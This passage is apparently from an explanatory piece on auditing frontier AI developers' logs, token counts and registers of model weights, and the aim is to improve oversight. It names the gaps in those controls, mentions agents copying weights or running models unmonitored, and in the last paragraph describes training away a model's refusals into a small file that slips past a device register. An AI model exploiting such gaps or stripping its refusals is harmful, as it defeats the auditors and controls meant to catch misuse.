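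Reading a random sample of the log is less reliable. If ten of 5,000 queries were outside the permit's purpose and the auditor read 500 at random, she would miss all ten about 35% of the time. She would do better to read all 500 free-form questions first, since those are the easiest for a dishonest user to misuse, and then sample the rest.

Records that the developer doesn't control are especially useful. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the July intrusion, according to SC Media, and an auditor could compare such a record with the developer's own. She could also compare the developer's log with the number of tokens its servers generated. If the servers generated 60 million tokens and the log accounts for only 50 million, the other 10 million came from unrecorded use.

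Some misuse would leave no trace in these records, such as an evaluator memorising an answer or photographing a screen. Copies of the model are a larger problem. The EU Code requires an alert if someone copies unreleased weights to an unmanaged device, and the US agencies single out the channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. But the Code's register of devices lists only the copies that someone has entered, and comparing tokens works only on servers the auditor knows about.

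A helpful-only version can be harder to find than a second full copy of a model. Someone with access to an ordinary model can train away its refusals and save the changes as a small separate file. Anyone with the original weights can then apply that file when they run the model, so the register would still list one ordinary model on an approved machine.
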